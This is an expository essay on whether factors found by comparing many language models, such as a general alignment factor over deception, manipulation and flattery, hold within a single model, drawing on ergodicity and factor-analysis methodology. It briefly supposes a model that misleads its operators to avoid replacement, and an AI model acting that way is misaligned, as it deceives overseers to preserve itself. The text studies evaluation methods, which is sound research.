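# Ergodicity and factor analysis of language models: whether factors found across many models hold within one

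## What a factor is, and the different data it can be computed from

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why measured variables rise and fall together. The analyst assumes that they all depend on a few unobserved variables, called factors. Charles Spearman devised it in 1904 for a single factor, and Louis Thurstone and others extended it to several. Psychologists have used it widely to study intelligence and personality. Researchers have recently applied it to language models, treating each model like a person who takes a set of tests.

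In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) scored 24 language models on 37 behaviours, including strategic deception and coercive persuasion, and found that models which did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most of the others. They interpreted this as a general alignment factor. Suppose a company uses one of these models for customer service, and the model rarely deceived anyone in testing. Can the company conclude from the factor that the model will also rarely manipulate customers? Can it go further and conclude that the model has a goal of dealing honestly with people, which shows in both behaviours?

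The factor came from comparing 24 models, but these questions are about a single model. Peter Molenaar, a psychology methodologist, argued that structure found by comparing people need not hold within any one of them unless the process is ergodic, meaning that one person's averages over time equal the population's averages at one time. How his argument applies to language models depends on what a factor is and which data it is computed from.

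### Covariance and the common factor model

The raw material is a table with one column for each behaviour. To get the covariance of two behaviours, x and y, take each row, subtract the column's average from each score, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all rows:

cov(x, y) = average of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y)

The covariance is positive when rows with an above-average score on x tend to have an above-average score on y. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The formula is the same whether a row stands for a language model, a person or a single conversation.

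The common factor model describes each score as the sum of two parts. For behaviour j,

xⱼ = λⱼF + uⱼ

where F is the value of the factor on that row, λⱼ is the loading (how strongly behaviour j depends on the factor), and uⱼ is the unique part: whatever affects this behaviour and none of the others, measurement error included. The usual assumptions are that the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. It follows that two behaviours covary only through the factor, and that their covariance is λⱼ × λₖ × the variance of F. If one could hold F fixed, the covariance would vanish.

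With many behaviours and several factors, the same statement takes matrix form:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

Here Σ contains the covariances of the observed behaviours. Λ contains the loadings, with one row per behaviour and one column per factor, and Λᵀ is its transpose. Φ contains the variances and covariances of the factors, and Θ contains the unique variances. In words, the observed covariance equals the loadings times the factor covariance times the transposed loadings, plus the unique variance.

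Nobody observes F, so it has no natural unit, and analysts commonly fix its variance at 1. If the behaviours are also standardised and each depends on only one factor, a loading is the correlation between the behaviour and the factor, as the psychologist David Kenny notes. The squared loading is then the share of the behaviour's variance that the factor explains.

### Three behaviours and one factor

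Take three behaviours: deceiving the user, manipulating the user and flattering the user. Let their loadings on a single factor be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each correlation is the product of two loadings:

- deception and manipulation: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- deception and flattery: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- manipulation and flattery: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

An analyst sees only the three correlations and has to work backwards. Multiplying the two that involve deception and dividing by the third leaves the square of deception's loading, because the other two loadings cancel:

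λ₁ = √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = √0.49 = 0.7

Repeating this step for the other two behaviours gives loadings of 0.6 and 0.5. Two behaviours would not have been enough, because a correlation of 0.42 could come from loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 or from 0.84 and 0.5. This is why a factor normally needs at least three indicators, a rule Kenny also gives. Even three indicators don't determine the signs, because loadings of −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5 produce the same correlations. The factor can therefore be called either "dishonesty" or "honesty".

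The factor explains 49 per cent of the variance in deception, 36 per cent in manipulation and 25 per cent in flattery, which is about 37 per cent of their total variance. The remaining 63 per cent is unique to the individual behaviours. So even with a real common factor of this size, a case can quite easily be low on deception and high on manipulation.

A perfect fit to three correlations is weak evidence that one factor lies behind them, because the model has three loadings to adjust and only three numbers to match. Adding a fourth behaviour makes a proper test possible, because there are then six correlations for four loadings. If the fourth loading is 0.4, the new correlations are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. If one factor explains all six correlations, the products 0.42 × 0.20, 0.35 × 0.24 and 0.28 × 0.30 must be equal, and here all three are 0.084. In real data they will differ somewhat, and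 the analyst has to judge whether chance accounts for the difference.

Chance can change the estimates a lot when there are few rows. With 24 rows, the standard error of a correlation of 0.30 is about 0.19. If the sample gave 0.11 instead of 0.30, the formula for the first loading would give 1.16, which is impossible for a correlation. Using more behaviours makes the estimates steadier but does not add rows.

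Many published "factors" are principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of the measured variables, chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. It is computed from the behaviours, whereas in the factor model the behaviours depend on the factor. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* illustrates the difference with six variables whose loadings run from 0.9 down to 0.4. Factor analysis recovers all six loadings and attributes 45 per cent of the variance to the factor. The first principal component has loadings from 0.88 down to 0.50 and accounts for 52 per cent, because it also absorbs some of the variance that belongs to single variables. The gap widens with fewer variables. In the three-behaviour example, the first component would have loadings of 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71 and would account for 57 per cent of the variance, compared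 with 37 per cent for the factor.

With two or more factors, infinitely many combinations of loadings and factor covariances reproduce the same Σ. The analyst picks one by "rotating" the solution according to an added principle, such as preferring loadings that are mostly near zero. Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's who did much to bring factor analysis into the study of personality, knew this problem well. *Personality structure and measurement* (Revelle, 2009), a commentary on his work, calls this ambiguity the "Achilles heel" of the factors he derived and describes his remedy, which was to look for factors that recur across different samples and different sets of variables.

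Cattell held that factors found in this way were causes. McArdle (1984), in *On the Madness in His Method*, traces this reading to the form of Cattell's basic equation, which treats every observed variable as a weighted sum of unobserved ones, so that the factors determine the scores and not the reverse. But the analyst assumes this direction. A good fit shows that the correlations are consistent with a common cause, but other arrangements can produce the same correlations. For example, if some developers train against both deception and manipulation while others train against neither, a factor will appear across their models even if no single mechanism inside a model links the two behaviours.

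### Cattell's data box

In 1946 Cattell proposed a scheme for considering which rows a factor analysis should use. It arranges psychological data in a box whose three edges are persons, tests and occasions. For language models the edges are individuals, behaviours and occasions, where an occasion is one situation, conversation or step in a run at which an observer scores a set of behaviours together. Each cell holds xᵢⱼₜ, the score of individual i on behaviour j at occasion t. Covariances are computed from a two-dimensional table, so the analyst must take a slice of the box or average over one of its edges.

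| Design | What stays fixed | What the analyst correlates | What the rows are |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-technique | one occasion, or an average over occasions | behaviours | individuals |
| P-technique | one individual | behaviours | occasions |
| Q-technique | one occasion, or an average over occasions | individuals | behaviours |

Cattell, Cattell and Rhymer (1947) distinguished R-technique from P-technique in a footnote to *P-Technique Demonstrated in Determining Psychophysiological Source Traits in a Normal Individual*. Both correlate test variables, but R-technique does so over a series of persons and P-technique over a series of occasions within a single person. Cattell and his coauthors added that practically every factor analysis published up to then had used R-technique, and that the few others had used Q-technique. Cattell (1952) returned to the designs and how they relate in *The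 three basic factor-analytic research designs*.

The 1947 paper was the first trial of P-technique. Cattell and colleagues obtained a fatigue factor from one normal person's psychological and physiological measurements, along with several others that they identified with the general personality factors of earlier R-technique research. The two slices therefore appeared to agree. But a study of one person cannot show how often such agreement occurs, and deciding that two factors are the same involves some judgement about which loadings have to match.

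In *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise*, Strohacker, Keegan and colleagues (2021) ran factor analyses both across people and within individual people. They asked 572 people at a university gym to rate twelve items, such as "energetic", "drained" and "achy", once, and ran a single R-technique analysis with one row per person. They then had 29 other people rate the same twelve items on their phones several times a day for two weeks. Each person supplied between 42 and 56 sets of ratings, and the researchers ran a separate P-technique analysis for each person. They point out that the same factor-analytic procedures work for both kinds of data.

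For language models, the R-technique slice gives the between-model structure, the pattern of covariation among behaviours when one compares different models. The P-technique slice gives the within-model structure, the pattern of covariation among behaviours across the occasions on which one observes a single model. Written out, the two equations have the same form:

between models: Σ_B = Λ_B Φ_B Λ_Bᵀ + Θ_B

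within model i: Σᵢ = Λᵢ Φᵢ Λᵢᵀ + Θᵢ

Each symbol has its own subscript because the algebra does not require the loadings, the factor covariances or the unique variances to be equal. Even the number of factors (the number of columns in Λ) may differ between the two equations or between models.

The three-behaviour example fits either equation. If the correlations of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30 come from a comparison of many models, deception's loading of 0.7 means that models higher on the factor deceive more. If the same correlations come from several hundred conversations with one model, the loading is still 0.7, but it means that this model deceives more in conversations where the factor is high. The 37 per cent of variance explained is then a share of the fluctuation in one model's behaviour rather than of the differences among models. For the company with its customer-service model, the second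 reading would support a warning such as "if it has started to flatter, watch for deception". The first reading would support that warning only if there were some further reason to think that the two structures agree.

The box also allows designs that combine slices. Revelle describes studies that run a P-technique analysis on each person, then use the loadings as data to study how the structure of moods differs between people. In 1966 Cattell added two more edges to the box, for background conditions and observers. The observer edge matters for language models because the observer is often another language model. Petrova and Burden, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the transcripts. A judge that treats deceptive and manipulative conduct as the same fault will raise the correlation between the two scores in any slice.

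### What it means to attribute a goal to a model

Here, a language model has a goal if it has a lasting disposition to bring about some outcome and adapts its behaviour to the circumstances in whatever way serves that outcome. For example, a model with the goal of avoiding replacement would mislead its operators when the truth might get it replaced, and tell them the truth when that made replacement less likely. This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open what inside the model produces it. It is close to the view of Petrova and Burden, who hold that a model's values show in what it does when something tests them.

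An attribution of this kind predicts what one model will do in a given situation, and it can be true even if no other model exists. A factor across models cannot be a property of a single model in the same way, because a single row of data has no covariance to analyse. A single model can have a position on the factor, which describes how it compares with the other models in the sample.

Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, separates questions about populations, such as how common a disorder is, from questions about how a person functions, and complains that psychologists often try to answer the second kind with data suited to the first. He cites John Richters's review of 39 longitudinal studies from eleven leading journals. The typical paper opened with a question about individuals, moved without comment to aggregate statistics, and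 returned to individuals in its discussion. A paper on language models would follow the same pattern if it opened with a question about what a model values, factor-analyzed a table of model averages, and closed with conclusions about what a model values.

Nesselroade and Molenaar (2022), in *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science*, argue that the individual is the proper unit of analysis for behaviour. They suggest that one way to predict what an individual will do is to use its past behaviour instead of its differences from others. Their argument covers living things, whose movements depend partly on internal states such as hunger, but not inanimate objects, which outside forces move entirely. Language models do not fit neatly into either category. But different models answer the same prompt differently, so the prompt alone does not determine what a model does, and the model's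 own past responses are an obvious source of evidence.

That record has to contain the right kind of variation. Covariance measures how two variables depart from their averages together, so a model that deceived and manipulated to the same degree in every conversation would show no within-model covariance between them, even if it were strongly disposed to both. P-technique can detect the influence of a goal only if the occasions differ in how much is at stake for that goal, with deception advancing it on some occasions but not on others.

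## Molenaar's argument, premise by premise

Ergodicity, a concept from physics, concerns whether observing many particles at one moment can show how a single particle behaves over a long time. Molenaar brought the concept into psychology to criticise the field's reliance on comparisons between people (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025, *Ergodicity in psychology*). In terms of Cattell's data box, he asked when R-technique and P-technique must give the same results.

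### Time averages and population averages

Let x(i, t) be the score of individual i on occasion t, such as how much language model i deceives the user in conversation t. One can average these scores in two directions. The time average follows one individual over more and more occasions:

time average for individual i = (1/T) × [x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … + x(i, T)], as T → ∞

The ensemble average stays on one occasion and runs over the whole population, which physicists call the ensemble:

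ensemble average on occasion t = (1/N) × [x(1, t) + x(2, t) + … + x(N, t)], as N → ∞

A process is ergodic if these two averages are equal for every individual and occasion, and if the same holds for every other quantity that can be averaged. The definition allows exceptions that have probability zero. The other quantities include squared scores, products of the scores on two behaviours, and products of one score with the next, so the variances, the covariances and the dependence of later scores on earlier ones must also match. Loadings come from covariances, so if the process is ergodic and there is enough data, a factor analysis of many individuals on one occasion gives the same number of factors and the same loadings as a factor analysis of one individual on many occasions.

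Molenaar bases his argument on a theorem that George David Birkhoff published in 1931. Birkhoff proved that if a process is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time, each individual's time average settles on a definite value as the record grows longer. This value can differ from one individual to another. For all individuals to share one value, which is then also the ensemble average, the population must contain no permanent divisions. A population of language models is permanently divided if some are honest in every conversation and others are dishonest in every conversation. There is no such division if every model switches between honest and dishonest spells at rates that are the same for all models.

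Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions for Gaussian processes, in which the scores follow a joint normal distribution:

- Stationarity: the process has a constant mean and no cycles, and the dependence between two scores varies only with how far apart in time they are.
- Homogeneity: every individual follows "exactly the same dynamic model".

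For a factor model, stationarity means the loadings and other parameters stay constant over time. Homogeneity means every individual has the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same measurement error variances and the same factor correlations.

The restriction to Gaussian processes simplifies the argument, because means and covariances completely determine a normal distribution. Scores for a rare behaviour such as outright deception might not be normally distributed, since they could be zero in most conversations and high in a few. Two individuals could then have the same means and covariances but differ in, for example, how bad their worst conversations are.

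### A process can be stationary without being ergodic

Suppose that each score is the sum of two parts:

x(i, t) = m(i) + e(i, t)

Here m(i) is individual i's fixed average, and e(i, t) is a random fluctuation with a mean of zero. In a large hypothetical population of language models, half have an average deception score of 2 out of 10 and half have an average of 6. The fluctuations have a variance of 1 in every model and are independent from one conversation to the next.

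Nothing about this process changes over time. Each model fluctuates around a constant level, and the scores of the whole population have the same distribution on every occasion. The process is therefore stationary, but the averages over time and over the population disagree:

| | Within a model with m = 2 | Within a model with m = 6 | Across all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 | 5 |
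| Correlation between scores on two occasions | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The population mean is 4, but no model has an average of 4. Longer observation makes this clearer, because after 10,000 conversations the standard error of a model's average is 0.01. The population variance of 5 is the variance of the stable averages (4) plus the variance of the fluctuations (1).

The correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from stable differences between the models. If a researcher tests all the models twice, those that deceived more in the first conversation will tend to deceive more in the second. This is easy to misread as deception carrying over from one conversation to the next, but within any one model, the score in one conversation does not help predict the score in the next. Because the differences between models are stable, the correlation does not weaken however far apart the two conversations are.

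The process is not homogeneous here. The fluctuations follow the same rule in every model, but the mean is also part of the process, and the models have different means. Hamaker and Schuurman describe a similar case. An imaginary researcher finds that an alcoholic drink makes all his participants less anxious by the same amount. He then compares a large sample of people on a single evening and finds that those who drank more are more anxious. People respond identically to a drink, but their average drinking and anxiety differ, which is enough to make the process non-ergodic. *What ergodicity means for you* uses simulated examples and analytic results to show that processes within people can be independent of the differences between people.

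### The 2004 manifesto

Molenaar put this mathematics to work in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with the individual case. His argument has four premises:

1. Claims about how an individual works concern that individual's variation over occasions.
2. Between-person analysis measures how individuals differ at a fixed time.
3. The results of studying these two kinds of variation agree in general only if the process is ergodic.
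4. Psychological processes rarely meet the conditions for ergodicity.

Molenaar concludes that psychologists cannot take results from comparisons between people and apply them to individuals, and that they need to study individuals one at a time.

In later articles, Molenaar represents a person as a dynamic system that produces many measurable processes over time, including emotional, cognitive and physiological ones. On this view, a result that does not apply to individuals may still be useful in epidemiology or sociology, but it has no direct importance for a science of how individuals function. Between-person analysis treats people as interchangeable when it pools their scores, and Molenaar and Ram (2009), in *Advances in Dynamic Factor Analysis of Psychological Processes*, compare them to the atoms of a homogeneous gas. Molenaar points out that the conditions for ergodicity rarely hold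 because learning, habituation, development and adaptation all involve growth or decline, so the processes are almost never stationary.

### How much the argument proves

Hamaker and Schuurman quote the manifesto's claim that "psychometrics and statistical modeling as we now know it in psychology are incomplete", because the scientific study of the individual is missing. This claim is fairly modest, and the premises support it. If a process is not ergodic, a between-person result is not mathematically guaranteed to hold within a person, though it still may. In that case, a correlation between flattery and deception across models would not be enough for the company with the customer-service model to justify the earlier warning about flattery, or to assume that the two are unrelated within its own model.

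Elsewhere Molenaar puts the conclusion more strongly. Molenaar and Ram write that without ergodicity "no a priori relationship exists" between the results of R-technique and P-technique, so neither can be derived from the other in advance. But in the preceding sentence they write that lawful relationships between the two kinds of variation do not exist for non-ergodic processes, and Molenaar repeats this in 2015. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) state that between-person analyses provide no information about the individual, except in the rare cases where a process meets the conditions.

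These stronger statements go beyond the premises. In the example of the two kinds of language model, the population variance always equals the variance of the stable averages plus the average variance within models. This is a lawful relation, so the population data contain some information about individuals. A population variance of 5, for example, implies that the variance within models cannot exceed 5 on average, although this limit is loose and does not describe any particular model.

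In *On the necessity to use person-specific data analysis approaches in psychology*, Molenaar (2013) offers analytic proof that studies of development should analyse variation within individuals. Mathematics can establish that the structure of variation within an individual may differ from the structure across individuals. We need data to find out whether they do differ for a given set of behaviours, and by how much.

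### Claims about where an individual stands

Some claims about an individual don't concern its variation over occasions. "This model deceives less than most others" is a claim about one model, but it compares that model's average, m(i), with the other models' averages. A company choosing between suppliers would want to know whether the claim is true, and can only find out by comparing models.

A factor found across models can also support a prediction of this kind. Suppose that deception and manipulation correlate at 0.42 across models, as in the earlier three-behaviour example, and that the company's model is one standard deviation below average on deception. The best linear prediction is that it will be 0.42 standard deviations below average on manipulation. This prediction requires the company's model to come from the same population as the sampled models, but it does not require the process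 to be ergodic. The prediction is rather uncertain, because its error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.42²), or about 0.91. If the scores are normally distributed, about 32 per cent of models with this deception score will manipulate more than the average model.

Comparisons between models do not show what makes a model deceive in one conversation and tell the truth in the next. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that a factor can cause the scores that indicate it, but argue that in a measurement model for differences between people, this causal relation does not apply to the individual. To justify a causal conclusion about an individual, a researcher has to explicitly model the processes within that individual.

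The claim that a model has a goal, in the sense defined earlier, is a claim about the processes within that model, because it implies something about when the model will and won't deceive. Molenaar's first premise therefore applies to goals, although it doesn't hold for every claim about an individual.

Each individual's row in a between-person analysis may also be an average over many occasions, rather than a measurement at one fixed time. Averaging does not bring the analysis closer to the variation within individuals. In the example, if each row is a model's average over 100 conversations, the variance between rows falls from 5 to 4.01. Averaging removes nearly all of the fluctuation within each model, so what remains is almost entirely stable differences between models.

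Molenaar also counts multilevel modelling, which estimates individual-level and group-level effects together, among the techniques that rely on between-person variation. That seems too sweeping, because with repeated measurements of each model, a multilevel analysis of the example could estimate the variance of 4 between models separately from the variance of 1 within them. The premise accurately describes data with one row per individual, whatever technique the analyst uses.

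### Whether ergodicity is necessary

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) wrote in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* that inferences from group data generalise to individuals only when the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) objected in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a letter to the same journal (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), that this treats a sufficient condition as necessary. They added that Fisher and his coauthors had briefly acknowledged the point.

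Ergodicity is necessary if every mean, variance, covariance and pattern over time must be the same in the population and in each individual, because that is what ergodicity means. But researchers usually want to infer something much more specific about the individual from the population, such as a correlation or a set of loadings, and this can match even when other statistics differ.

Suppose each model in the example has a stable average for manipulation as well as for deception, and both traits have a variance of 4 between models and 1 within them. Suppose also that the stable averages correlate at 0.42 across models, and that the fluctuations around them correlate at 0.42 within each model. The correlation across models on any one occasion is then also 0.42. The process is not ergodic, because the models have different averages, but an analyst who assumed that the between-model correlation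 holds within one model would be right.

The analyst could not tell this from the between-model data, though, because the same 0.42 could arise with no correlation within any model. So Adolf and Fried are right about the logic, but someone who wants to rely on agreement without ergodicity still needs a reason to expect it.

They suggest that such a reason might come from "conditional equivalence", their term for when a process may be ergodic once one has controlled for the sources of difference between individuals or of change over time. Suppose all the models with an average deception score of 2 come from one developer, and all those with an average of 6 from another. A researcher who looks only at the first developer's models on a single occasion will find a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, exactly as within any one of those models. Similarly, if every model became more deceptive over time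 at the same rate, subtracting that trend would remove the instability.

A study's design can help when the researcher does not know what distinguishes the individuals. In Adolf and Fried's example, a clinical trial, random assignment deals with unobserved differences between patients given a drug and patients given a placebo. If things are stable over time, researchers can then interpret the drug's effect as an effect within the average person. But the average person may not resemble any actual patient. If a drug lowers a symptom score by 3 points in half the patients and raises it by 1 point in the other half, the average effect is a reduction of 1 point.

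Conditional equivalence also becomes less useful as the number of conditions grows. Adolf and Fried accept that the phenomenon, the population and the time span determine how many sources of difference a researcher has to control for, and whether the resulting inference still means much. In the extreme case, each model has its own average for unknown reasons. A researcher can still subtract that average from the model's scores, but estimating it takes many observations of that model, which is the kind of data Molenaar asks for.

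Researchers can also use theory to get from findings about groups to conclusions about individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, read Molenaar as claiming that evidence from groups and evidence from individuals can converge only if ergodicity holds. They agree that a direct statistical inference from one level to the other is generally impossible. But they point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by systematically comparing people, even though the causal process takes place within each person.

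Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that a theory about the process within individuals has consequences both for how one person changes over time and for how people differ. Differences between people that do not fit the theory count against it, so researchers can use them to narrow down the possible theories without assuming that the statistical patterns within and between people match. The theory has to be formal, they argue, so that mathematical analysis or simulation can show what it implies at each level. They describe this kind of inference as weaker than direct statistical inference. For a language model, such a theory would have to specify how a goal produces deception and manipulation in different situations, and then derive the pattern across models from that. A factor analysis of the models' scores does not show how a goal produces these behaviors.

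### Departures come in degrees

Homogeneity requires every individual to have exactly the same parameters, so any difference between two individuals violates it. Any real population is therefore very likely to be non-ergodic, but for the same reason, calling a population non-ergodic is less informative than it sounds.

Suppose the two kinds of language model have average deception scores of 3.9 and 4.1 instead of 2 and 6, with everything else unchanged. The process is still not ergodic. But the population mean of 4 is now within 0.1 of every model's average, the population variance is 1.01 compared with 1 within each model, and the correlation between occasions across models has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.01. For most purposes, one could study this population on a single occasion and apply the results to any model in it. Adolf and Fried therefore describe a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic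 processes. Finding where human psychological processes or language models lie on that continuum requires measurement.

Stationarity is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the period considered. Hamaker and Schuurman note that most processes, and perhaps all, change over a whole lifetime, but that some are approximately stationary for shorter stretches. In one of their examples, students learning calculus become less frustrated as they get better at it, so their frustration scores trend downward over a term. The trend might disappear if the problems got harder as fast as a student improved, but this is unlikely to happen for every student. Measuring more often within the same period can also reveal changes that less frequent measurements miss. A claim that a process is stationary therefore has to specify a time span and a frequency of measurement.

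Some departures from ergodicity do not affect the interpretation of a factor. Molenaar's example is an array of radar stations tracking several aircraft. Each aircraft is a factor, and its reflected signal at each station gives the loadings. The loadings change continuously as the aircraft move, which violates the requirement of constant loadings, but it would be absurd to conclude that the aircraft are turning into different aircraft. Engineers know independently what these factors are, but we have no such knowledge of a factor such as honesty, so a change in its loadings could mean either that the same disposition now shows itself differently or that the factor is no longer the same.

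Molenaar holds that researchers can still generalise validly about individuals without ergodicity if they first analyse each individual separately and then look for what the individuals have in common. His 2013 article presents a method for identifying a dynamic model that all the individuals share, even when the separate analyses yield different models. Hamaker and Schuurman likewise argue that if a general law is a rule that applies to every case, researchers have to establish it by studying the cases over time, unless they assume ergodicity.

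## How the two structures come apart

When an analyst scores many models on one occasion each, the covariance between two behaviours combines the covariance between the models' stable averages with the covariance between each model's fluctuations around its own averages. These two covariances can differ in size and even in sign, and the analyst cannot separate them with only one row of data per model.

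### Splitting a covariance into two parts

Let x(i, t) and y(i, t) be individual i's scores for deception and manipulation on occasion t. As in the earlier example, each score is a stable average plus a fluctuation with a mean of zero:

x(i, t) = m_x(i) + e_x(i, t)

y(i, t) = m_y(i) + e_y(i, t)

If M_x is the population's average deception score, individual i departs from it on this occasion by

x(i, t) − M_x = [m_x(i) − M_x] + e_x(i, t)

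and the same holds for manipulation. The covariance across individuals is the average product of the two departures. Multiplying them out gives four terms. Two of these multiply a stable difference by a fluctuation, and they average to zero, because an individual's fluctuations average zero whatever its stable average is. That leaves:

covariance across individuals on one occasion = covariance of the individuals' stable averages + average of the within-individual covariances

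This is the law of total covariance. P-technique analyses the within-individual covariances. The equation requires stationarity and a separate random draw of the occasion for each individual. It doesn't require homogeneity, so individuals can have different covariances, because only the average of these covariances enters the equation.

If each row of the table is an average over T independent occasions, averaging divides the contribution of the fluctuations by T:

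covariance across individuals of T-occasion averages = covariance of the stable averages + (1/T) × average of the within-individual covariances

Both equations hold for every pair of behaviours, so they hold for the whole covariance matrix used in factor analysis. An R-technique analysis of single occasions mixes the stable differences between models with the fluctuations within them, and the mixture may resemble neither. Suppose one factor explains the differences between the models' averages, and another, with a different pattern of loadings, explains the fluctuations within every model. An analyst with single-occasion data will then need two factors, although one is enough at each level.

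### A positive correlation across models and a negative one within each

Suppose that developers differ in how thoroughly they train against both deception and manipulation. Across models, the stable averages for the two behaviours each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3, so they correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. Suppose also that the two behaviours are substitutes within a conversation, because successful deception makes manipulation unnecessary. Within every model, the two behaviours each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.8, so they correlate at −0.8.

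The correlation that an analyst finds across these models depends on how many occasions go into each row:

| Occasions per row | Covariance | Variance of each behaviour | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 3 − 0.16 = 2.84 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 3 − 0.016 = 2.984 | 4 + 0.02 = 4.02 | 0.74 |
| no limit | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Averaging over more occasions is good practice for comparing models because it removes noise, but here the noise is the within-model structure. The negative covariance within models lowers the correlation to 0.44 when each row is a single occasion, but has almost no effect when each row averages 50 occasions.

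In the company's customer-service model, manipulation is worst in the conversations with the least deception. If the company relied on the correlation of 0.74 and had its staff look for manipulation only in conversations where a monitor detects deception, they would miss the worst cases.

The single-occasion correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. When the same share s of each behaviour's variance comes from stable differences, the correlation is

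r = s × (correlation of the stable averages) + (1 − s) × (correlation within models)

In the example s is 4/5, so the single-occasion correlation is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.44. Suppose the analyst had instead chosen models from a few similar developers, so that the stable averages had a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.75. Then s would be 1/2 and the single-occasion correlation would be about −0.03. The models in this second sample fluctuate in the same way as those in the first, but their stable averages are more alike.

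A researcher can calculate the average within-model covariance from the individual scores, but not from the published averages alone. The covariance is 2.2 when each row holds one occasion and 2.984 when each row averages 50. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.784, which is 49/50 of the average within-model covariance, so the average within-model covariance is −0.8.

If the 50 occasions are consecutive steps in one run, and nine tenths of each fluctuation carries over to the next step, the fluctuations cancel much more slowly and the correlation across models is 0.64 instead of 0.74. Benchmarks also often give every model the same prompts, so the occasions aren't separate draws. In the extreme case, the fluctuations come entirely from the prompts, and each prompt shifts a given score by the same amount for every model. These shifts cancel when models are compared on the same prompt,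 so the correlation across models would be 0.75 even with a single prompt, while the correlation across prompts within each model would still be −0.8. Keeping the rows unaveraged would not help in that case.

### Typing speed, Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

Psychologists often illustrate this kind of reversal with typing, as in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. People who type faster typically make fewer errors, because good typists are both faster and more accurate. But a person who has to type faster than usual makes more errors.

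Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Three typists average 40, 60 and 80 words a minute and make 8, 5 and 2 errors per hundred words. Each makes one more error per hundred words for every 10 words a minute above their usual speed. Someone who knew only the three averages might advise the middle typist to speed up to 80 words a minute and expect 2 errors per hundred words, but the typist would make 7.

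The example compares a correlation across people with the effect of an intervention on one person. A correlation within one person is a third quantity. A typist who chooses her own speed might slow down for difficult passages and still make more errors in them. Her slow spells would then contain more errors, even though forcing her to speed up would add errors. So the company can use a within-model correlation of −0.8 to choose which conversations to check, but not to predict whether the model will manipulate more if further training stops it from deceiving.

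In Simpson's paradox, an association that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when an analyst pools the subgroups. Edward Simpson described it in 1951, and Udny Yule had discussed similar cases decades earlier. It occurs in the example if the analyst puts the conversations from all the models into one table, with one row per conversation. The correlation in that table is 0.44, although it is −0.8 within every model. Even thousands of conversations won't correct this reversal if the analyst ignores which model each one came from.

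The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how two variables are related among individuals from how their group averages are related. William Robinson drew attention to it in 1950 with United States census figures. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, yet foreign-born people were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. An analyst who uses a factor from a table of model averages to predict what changes from one conversation to the next risks the same mistake, with models in place of states and conversations in place of residents.

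Robinson compared group averages with individuals pooled from all the groups, which in the example is the difference between 0.74 and 0.44. Simpson's paradox concerns the difference between the pooled 0.44 and the −0.8 within each model. Both differences affect an inference from R-technique on averages to P-technique on one model.

### Models with different loadings

In this example, separating the conversations by model is enough to resolve Simpson's paradox, and the average within-model covariance describes every model correctly because all the models have the same covariance. When their covariances differ, the average may not describe any of them.

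Suppose that each model has a single factor with a variance of 1 that fluctuates from conversation to conversation. Deception has a loading of 0.8 in every model, while manipulation has a loading of 0.8 in half the models and −0.8 in the other half. Each behaviour has a unique variance of 0.36, so its total variance is 1, and all the models have the same average scores. The within-model covariance between the two behaviours is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the first half and −0.64 in the second, so the average across models is zero.

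In every model, a factor explains 64 per cent of the variance in both deception and manipulation. Deception predicts more manipulation in the first half of the models and less in the second half. But an analyst who scores each model once will find no correlation between the two behaviours, however many models the sample contains, and will conclude that they have no common factor.

Henk Kelderman and Molenaar proved a more general result in 2007. Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025), in *How to improve the regression factor score predictor*, summarise it: if individuals' loadings are normally distributed and independent of one another, the population covariance matrix is the same as if everyone had the same loadings. The reason is easy to see for a single factor. Let λᵢⱼ be individual i's loading for behaviour j, with mean λ̄ⱼ and variance σⱼ² across individuals, and let the factor have a variance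 of 1 and be independent of the loadings. Then

covariance of behaviours j and k = average of λᵢⱼλᵢₖ = λ̄ⱼλ̄ₖ

variance of behaviour j = λ̄ⱼ² + σⱼ² + unique variance of j

The covariances depend only on the mean loadings. Differences in loadings between individuals appear only in the variances, as the term σⱼ², which an ordinary factor model includes in the unique variance. The analyst will therefore mistake these differences for measurement error or for influences specific to one behaviour.

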